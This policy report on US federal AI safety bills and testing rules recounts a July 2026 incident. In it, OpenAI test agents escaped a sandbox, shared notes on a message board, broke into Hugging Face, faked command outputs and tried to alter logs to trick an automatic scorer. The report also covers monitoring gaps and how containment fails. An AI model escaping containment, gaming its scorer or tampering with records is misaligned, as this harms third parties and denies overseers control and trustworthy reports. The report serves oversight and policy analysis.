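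The act would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, as in California, but the framework would have to meet federal minimum requirements, and an independent auditor would check compliance every year. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private assessor with a federal licence. This organisation would continuously judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, and could see unredacted records at any time. If it decided that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce.

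The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, so together the two orders could stop a model for 135 days before the department needed a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and deliberate defiance would be a crime.

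An emergency order could stop a training run or an internal deployment, which SB 53 gives California no power to do. The definition of a reportable incident is also wider than California's, because the theft of model weights would count even if nobody was hurt. But the act would not make a developer wait for anyone before releasing a model. The secretary would have to learn about the danger in time to issue an order, usually from the assessor, and smaller developers would not have an assessor.

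Under the assessor's standard, safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer claims that a model will bring $200 billion in benefits, and the assessor thinks it has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass easily. Few people would accept a 1% chance of such a disaster so readily, and developers have an incentive to be optimistic about the benefits.

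Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a system with similar safety plans, outside evaluators and 72-hour warnings. Under this bill, however, the Commerce Department could halt a model's release or use only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other agency could suspend the model.

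A judge would protect companies from arbitrary orders, and a public ruling would give later developers some guidance. But the judge would have to weigh technical evidence quickly, and for a model that nobody has yet used, much of that evidence would come from the developer. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by the leading developers caused damage or deaths on the required scale. This suggests the power might rarely apply, although a judge might still have halted those models because the test concerns future risk. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the bill, which would make it much harder for the government to repeat the June suspension. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have a similar effect, because its emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk.

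The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power instead. Developers would have to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems, and they would have to report incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test with an unreleased model. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

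### Bills that require approval first

Other proposals would require developers to wait before releasing a model. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November, would make the NSA's review compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA a covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and planned release, before releasing it for the first time or after a substantial modification. The NSA would check whether the model had serious cyber abilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

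The bill lets a developer release its model if the government does not finish the review in time, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If Merlin's developer handed it over on 1 March and the NSA used the whole extension, the review would end on 30 April. On 1 May the developer could release Merlin even if the testers had found something worrying but had not finished writing it up. This exception stops a slow agency from blocking a product by doing nothing, but it also allows a release when the NSA has too few staff to finish the review on time.

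Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, under which a new Commerce Department regulator would have to approve an advanced model before release. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations for the testing.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have published it as a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models' unintended actions harm other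 people.

The SAFE AI Act would also regulate development. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the resources it puts into developing them, and to keep a given level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could prohibit a company from fully automating its AI research. No other proposal with published details goes as far. The drawback is that, although emergency orders would be available almost at once, most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the act became law on 1 July 2027, the main duties would begin on 1 January 2029.

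The remaining proposals are less developed or have stalled. In September, opponents blocked a bill that would have created a safety board with 45 days of access to models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), published the same month, describes a Senate draft that would let the federal government block releases, impose a *duty of care* (a general obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm), and override state AI laws. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require developers to obtain government authorisation.

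Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed regulating AI companies as well as their models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years. High-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities before release. The framework does not yet define "AI company".

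| Proposal | Who decides | On what standard | Stages covered | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, internal use and release | Introduced; Trahan is revising it |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Release and use | Private draft |
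| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | An incident that the developer must report | Systems offered to others; not testing | In a House committee |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Whether the developer followed the NSA's recommendations | Before release | In two House committees |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce Department regulator | Approval after independent assessment | Before release | Introduced 3 December |
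| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of commerce and CAISI | Government safety standards | Development, internal use and release | Discussion draft |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Federal government | Whether the model is unsafe | Release | Draft |
| Jayapal's charter plan | Congress or a new authority | Safety shown in government tests | The company's operation, and release | Outline, not a bill |

### What testers can learn in 30 days

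Thirty days is close to the 20 business days (four weeks) that the European Code of Practice gives as an appropriate time for testing one kind of risk. With enough staff, government testers could study several risks at once, but they would have little time left to repeat the tests after the developer changed its safeguards.

Hacking is probably the ability best suited to a short review, because testers can easily check whether the model got into the target computer. The NSA also knows secret attack methods. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. It is harder to find out in a month whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, because that may require experiments with people in a laboratory. It is harder still to learn how a model would behave over months of independent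 work, especially if it can tell that it is being tested.

Lawmakers may also be assuming that tests exist when they do not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal for depending on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and a body of certified assessors that do not yet exist. It warns in particular that if Congress overrode state laws at once and the federal tests took years to develop, neither would apply in the meantime. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare avoid this gap by leaving stronger state laws in place. One of them is the revised FRONTIER Act, whose July version would have displaced those laws.

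### What waiting costs

The dispute over 14, 30 or 90 days is partly about money. If a new model would bring its developer an extra $2 billion a year, a delay of 14 days would cost about $77 million in lost or postponed revenue, 30 days about $164 million, and 90 days nearly $500 million. Delay can also harm the public. A hospital's security staff, for example, would wait longer for a tool that could find flaws in the hospital's software. The order's early access for trusted partners partly addresses this problem.

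A review may delay release by much less than its full length, because the government can test while the developer does. A 30-day review would have fit easily into GPT-4's six months of internal use, but it would have taken up most of the six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If a developer kept changing the model until the last week, the government would also be testing an outdated version.

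These sums show how large penalties need to be. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, ignoring an emergency order for 30 days could cost a company $300 million, more than the $164 million in the example, and its executives would also risk prosecution. The act's ordinary fine of $1 million a day would total $30 million over the same period, which some companies might pay to launch on time.

### Secret thresholds and favoured companies

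If the NSA published its benchmark instead of keeping it classified, developers could train their models on the questions, and attackers would learn which methods the government considers most dangerous. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, and a company can ask about its own model in advance.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the rules are the same for everybody. If the NSA designates one company's model but not a rival's with a similar score on public tests, they can't tell whether the difference comes from a classified result or from political favour. The companies that cooperate also help to choose the trusted partners, who get a valuable tool before their competitors. The NSA's own work includes breaking into foreign networks, so a model that is too dangerous to release may be very useful to it.

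Trump's dealings with Nvidia support these worries to some extent. Lau and colleagues report that when Jensen Huang, who had signed the September accord, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November over an affair with a woman whom officials suspected of spying for China, Trump lobbied the board directly to bring him back. An administration willing to intervene like this could use a power over releases to reward its friends. Written findings, time limits, hearings and court review, as in the FRONTIER Act, would make that harder than it is under export law.

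Senator Elizabeth Warren draws the opposite conclusion from the same scandal, arguing that Huang's conduct proves that technology companies cannot police themselves. The conflict of interest is plain even without Huang, because a company that decides on its own release bears all the losses from a delay but only part of the losses from a disaster. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight is becoming harder because it is harder to understand why more powerful models act as they do. Outsiders therefore have less chance of catching a company's mistake once the model is in use.

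Giving an official the power to refuse a release mainly raises *a* in the earlier formula, which reduces risk more when the tests catch more of the dangerous models. With the same 10% starting risk and 95% compliance, raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the remaining risk from 7.6% to 5.5% if the tests catch half of the dangerous models, and from 5.7% to 1.9% if they catch nine in ten.

### Prospects in the new Congress

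None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Lieu wants his bill passed before then. Trahan may go ahead with the revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. According to Lau and colleagues, the changes would widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

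Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Some of their senior members have already committed to federal testing. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, included it in the principles described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Senator John Hickenlooper wants strong requirements for third-party evaluation, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The Commerce Committee's current chairman, Republican Ted Cruz, told reporters he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk.

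Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone votes. Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for agreement but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The bills most likely to survive are probably those closest to what the administration already does, such as a bill requiring NSA review of models before release. Those bills would do little to regulate training or internal use.

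## The Hugging Face attack: harm during testing, before any release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both push developers to test for this kind of hacking ability before a release, but this attack happened during such a test.

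### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says it ran the tasks in a sandbox meant to have no internet access. It switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products to measure the most its models could do. The European Code similarly tells companies to give testers the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, so realistic testing involves running a model in its most dangerous form.

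Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers who investigated the attack, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers. The rest came from a research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it.

### Warnings from May to July

The agents' behaviour did not come out of nowhere. The dates below are from OpenAI's report.

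| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the people involved did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for each other in an internal software store during training | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed the notes and the internet access at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store during an ExploitGym test | OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
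| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI found the takeover, shut the store down and fixed the flaws it knew of |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI investigated an alert, linked its agents to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |
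| 21 July | | OpenAI made its role public |

Better detection would not have solved everything, because responders had already worked out on 27 June that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the store as a message board. When the store failed a week later, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance. They approved fixes for the known flaws, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. In the earlier formula, the problem was at least partly a low *a*, the chance that someone acts on a finding.

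OpenAI also had gaps in detection. It had software that read its models' *chain of thought*, the working notes a model writes before it acts, but applied it mainly when staff used models for coding, and much less during training and tests. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and a warning can reach the right people without stopping anything, as the June alert did.

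### The attack, and who noticed it

Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

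Hugging Face noticed the attack first, contained it, reported it to law enforcement and published a disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI's alert three days later concerned its own systems, and its staff found the stolen Hugging Face credentials and made the connection only while investigating that alert. The agents had begun their attack nine days earlier.

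The test explains much of the agents' behaviour. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some of its models for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour increased during one of the research model's training runs.

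The agents quickly found a way to cheat on every task. Their written reasoning shows that they then expected the automatic scorer to fail them for cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Some faked the output of their own commands. Greenblatt found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

The outside investigation is valuable but narrow. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for the non-profit Redwood Research. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts. But the agreement limited them to the agents' behaviour around 7–13 July and excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The account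 of why those safeguards failed therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which has been fairly candid about it. The missed warnings listed in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) come from the company's own report.

Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, and Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Not all of these were break-ins, and companies that look harder will find more, so the counts are a poor way to rank developers. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least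 review the company's investigation.

### Which duties applied in July

SB 53 requires a **release report** when a developer makes a new model available to outsiders. OpenAI never made the research model available to outsiders, so that model did not need a report. GPT-5.6 Sol did, but the required contents listed in Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* include nothing about how a company contains a model during tests.

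The duty to follow a published framework looks more promising, because SB 53 requires the framework to cover the risks of internal use. OpenAI says it meets this requirement with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document that is also its public summary under the European Code. The framework applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets round human oversight. OpenAI describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as "exploratory". If this text was in force in July, OpenAI had promised very little about test environments. It does say in the document that it continuously monitors the environments in which it keeps its frontier models, and a prosecutor could argue that this was untrue of the sandbox.

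SB 53 also requires a review before a company uses a model "extensively" inside the business, but the law does not define that word. OpenAI could argue that a few researchers running tests do not amount to extensive use.

Large developers send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but these are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's covered the research model. Even a frank quarterly summary could easily have arrived too late, since the agents went from their new message board to a break-in within three days. The summaries are also required to cover only assessments of catastrophic risk, and a company could honestly conclude that a hacking test in a sandbox posed no such risk.

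**Incident reporting** is the closest call. Nobody was hurt, so the attack did not count as a reportable loss of control under SB 53. The remaining possibility is the clause on models that deceive their developer to get round its monitoring. Three questions would decide whether it applied:

- Was ExploitGym designed to bring out deception? Probably not, since it measures hacking, so the exemption for such tests would not help OpenAI.
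- Did the agents deceive *the developer*? They faked command outputs and tried to alter logs, but mostly to fool an automatic scorer.
- Did this demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk? Reasonable people could disagree.

If the clause applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August, two weeks after the company disclosed it publicly. If the deadline is counted from 5 July, when OpenAI found the takeover, the report was due by 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If the takeover had met the definition of an incident in the vetoed SB 1047, that bill's 72-hour limit would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the break-in, and the state could then have asked why the tests had restarted.

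**The EU's rules** mostly apply to models on the European market, and whether they also cover testing is in dispute, as described earlier. The Commission would have a firmer basis for a case over GPT-5.6 Sol than over the research model if OpenAI had already put Sol on the European market, but that case would cover only a small part of the activity. If the European Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applied, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July. Such reports go to the AI Office, not to the public.

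Ordinary law applied at every stage of development. Hacking is a crime, but criminal cases usually depend on what a person intended. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Civil claims were still possible, and California brought one.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law but not SB 53, which the main press accounts of the claims do not mention either.

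The state could still use SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. Courts let the state use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which resembles a claim under SB 53 that a company did not follow its framework.

The state had good reasons to prefer the older laws. They don't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk or on what OpenAI chose to promise in its framework. The Unfair Competition Law has no exemption like SB 53's for misleading statements made in good faith. The older laws also let a judge order a company to change its behaviour, while SB 53 provides only for a fine.

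The state makes these allegations, none of which a court has yet ruled on:

- OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and the attack was "entirely foreseeable".
- The company misled the public by claiming that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight.
- It ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.
- Its agents also gained unauthorised access to other systems, including code databases and foreign government databases that hold health information.

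The state alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its report, OpenAI credits the discovery to its own alert on 19 July. The accounts can be partly reconciled, because OpenAI's systems raised the alert but the company needed Hugging Face's help to confirm what its agents had done.

California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. The state says it cannot tell, because OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it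 knew of and answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that the company obstructed the state's investigations. If the allegation is true, the state has not been able to get a clear picture of what goes wrong in testing from SB 53's reports.

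OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the behaviour, and would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general's office. He also pointed to the published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

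The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count violations differently. The orders matter more than the fines. They would require OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

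If the state wins, a judge may write the first binding American standard for testing frontier models. IBTimes UK reports that the state argues in its nuisance claim that unsafe testing could harm everyone who depends on the internet more than it benefits society. A judge with a detailed record can weigh those harms and benefits for one company, but the order would bind only OpenAI and would come after the harm.

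### What a testing standard would contain

A gate before testing would require a developer to show that it can contain and monitor a model before running it. OpenAI's own plan of action after the attack is a reasonable first draft of the requirements. The company says it now:

- runs high-risk model code in isolated environments, with no direct or indirect internet access
- puts two independent layers of network controls around that code
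- isolates or replaces the shared services that agents can reach
- is extending chain-of-thought monitoring to training and tests
- aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30

These are currently voluntary commitments that the company can change, but a law could make them mandatory. The 30-minute rules would be the easiest to enforce, because an inspector could compare the time of each alert with the time the work stopped. Such a rule would have required the on-call staff on 27 June to pause the test, because they had confirmed that the activity was real.

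Isolation is harder to regulate, because the agents used flaws that nobody had known about, and no inspector can check for an unknown flaw. A law can require several independent controls so that one flaw is not enough, but the scale of modern testing weakens that protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two controls fails against one agent in 20. If the failures are independent, one agent in 400 gets past both. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one gets out is about 95%. A third control of the same quality cuts it to about 14%. In reality, an agent that finds a way out may share it with the others, as happened here, and one flaw may defeat several controls at once. Containment therefore delays an escape, and it matters how quickly somebody notices and stops the test.

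Tighter containment can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to stop. On 8 May, a training agent tried to break out because it needed files from the internet to finish a spreadsheet task and had no internet access. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings most when the tools they expected were missing. A good standard would therefore also require developers to check that tasks are possible with the tools they allow, or to reward agents for reporting that a task is impossible.

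Companies may be able to keep some safeguards on during testing. OpenAI found in early experiments that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that it uses in its products. A hacking test might still work if the model is instructed to stay inside the sandbox, though the company would have to check that the instruction did not also make the model seem less capable. A filter that refuses every hacking request would have to be removed because it would ruin the test.

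### Safety cases before a run

A stricter law could require a *safety case* for each risky training run or test. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have used them for a long time. Applied to a test, the claim would be that the agents cannot do serious harm outside the sandbox before someone stops them. The developer would have to support each part of that claim with evidence:

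1. The sandbox has withstood attacks from a model at least as capable as the one under test.
2. Monitoring covers everything the agents can reach, including shared services.
3. Staff have practised stopping the test and know who has the authority to do it.
4. The developer has listed the events that would invalidate the argument, and will stop if one occurs.

The fourth part would have mattered most in July. OpenAI could probably have written a convincing safety case in April, when its engineers believed that the sandbox blocked the internet. The unauthorised access on 26 May and the takeovers in June and July would have contradicted it. A developer bound by its safety case would have had to stop and write a new argument before restarting the tests on 7 July. No rule in force required OpenAI to do more than satisfy itself that the flaws it knew of were fixed.

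Even so, a new safety case might not have prevented the attack. The leaders who dealt with the July failure did not know about the message board, so they could have written a sincere argument that left out the most important fact. Someone outside the company with access to the alert records might have noticed the omission. Good writing also makes a safety case more persuasive, and a company that needs one to continue its work has a strong incentive to believe its own argument.

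### Cost and the trigger

OpenAI's response gives some idea of what a delay costs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI says it restarted the run on 28 August. If a pause left 100,000 chips idle for ten days at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, it would cost $48 million. The cost would usually be lower, because a company would find other work for the chips and could write most of a safety case while preparing the run. Delay could cost more if rivals kept going, which is an argument for a rule that binds everyone.

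Deciding which runs need a safety case is harder. A computation threshold would work badly here, because the research model was about the same size as one that OpenAI already sold. The difference was its later training in persistence and teamwork. Requiring a safety case only at the start of each new giant training run could have missed this model, while requiring one before every experiment would overwhelm reviewers with paperwork.

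OpenAI favours a trigger based on capability. Lehane (2026), writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory, "capability-based" national safety rules. Such a trigger looks circular for a gate before testing, because a developer has to test a model to learn what it can do, and the test is the dangerous part. A law could avoid this problem by presuming that each new model is at least as capable as the developer's earlier ones until tests show otherwise. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity in February, five months before the attack, so this presumption would have covered the research model from the start of its training.

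Lawmakers would also have to choose which activities the rules cover. A rule for hacking tests run without safeguards would have covered ExploitGym but missed the training runs in May, where agents first left notes for each other while working on ordinary tasks. A compromise might apply the containment and monitoring standard whenever a model above the threshold can run code, and require a full safety case only when the developer also removes safeguards. Of the federal bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest, since it would require government tests before internal use. All of this depends on an honest rating of the earlier model, and under current law the developer does the rating itself.

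## The Boeing 737 MAX: an approval that rested on the maker's own assessment

Civil aviation has long had the kind of mandatory approval that the stricter AI bills would create. In the United States, airlines cannot carry passengers in a new model of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. By 10 March 2019, two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people. The official reviews found that Boeing had withheld important information during certification, but also that Boeing and the FAA had largely followed the required process.

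### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

Federal law lets the FAA have qualified private individuals carry out the examinations, tests and inspections needed to certify an airliner. At Boeing, a unit of the company's own employees decides on the FAA's behalf whether many parts of a design comply with the rules. A small FAA office oversees the unit.

After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office had 45, of whom only 24 were engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. The FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and handed over more as the project went on. It initially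 kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, a new flight-control function, but later delegated those too.

The FAA also treated the MAX as a new version of the 737, which it had first certified in 1967. When a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft, it has to show that the changed parts, and the parts that the change affects, meet the rules, which saves a lot of repeated work. The sensors that feed MCAS were the same as on the previous 737 and worked the same way, so nobody had a reason under this process to look at them again, even though the consequences of a wrong reading had changed.

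### One safety assessment, from rating to redesign

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and mounted them in a different place. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that the MCAS software was meant to keep the aircraft's handling consistent with earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated that the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots.

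Aircraft engineers rate each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and the rating determines how rare the failure has to be. Boeing rated an MCAS failure as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic". A hazardous failure may happen no more than about once in 10 million flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion, so rating a catastrophic failure as hazardous allows it to happen a hundred times as often. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies 15 million hours in total. It could have one or two hazardous failures of a given kind every year, but a catastrophic one only about every 67 years.

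Boeing met the one-in-10-million target partly by multiplying the chance of an MCAS failure by one in 1,000, the chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres at the time. This allowed the chance of the failure itself to be as high as one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this was not the industry's standard approach, and that the FAA guidance behind the one-in-1,000 figure was meant to help choose flight tests.

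The rating depended on pilots stopping a malfunction quickly. Boeing assumed they would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one to notice the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move only a little over one degree in that time. The reviewers found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind the four seconds. Part of the guidance dated to at least 1968, and it was written for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for events the pilots expected.

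Boeing had evidence against the assumption too. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that at least six internal Boeing documents recorded this result between 2015 and 2018. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about it, but none told the agency.

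The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS took its reading from only one at a time. In 2015, a Boeing employee acting for the FAA asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

**The later increase in MCAS's power.** Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 two senior managers approved a more powerful version. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, compared with 0.6 degrees before. According to the House committee, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. The international reviewers found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe the expanded function.

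Hours after the managers approved the change, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the first crash. According to Courthouse News, the inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff had heard about the changes but the engineers responsible for certification had not. Boeing's own chief project engineer, one of the two managers who approved the more powerful version, told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

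### Two crashes, and a forecast between them

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain's maintenance entry did not mention that they had cut the power. The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft and tried to counter MCAS as it pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

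On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on what to do if the stabiliser moves on its own. In December, its staff estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected the instructions to control the risk until Boeing changed the software. The public learned of the estimate a year later, through a House hearing.

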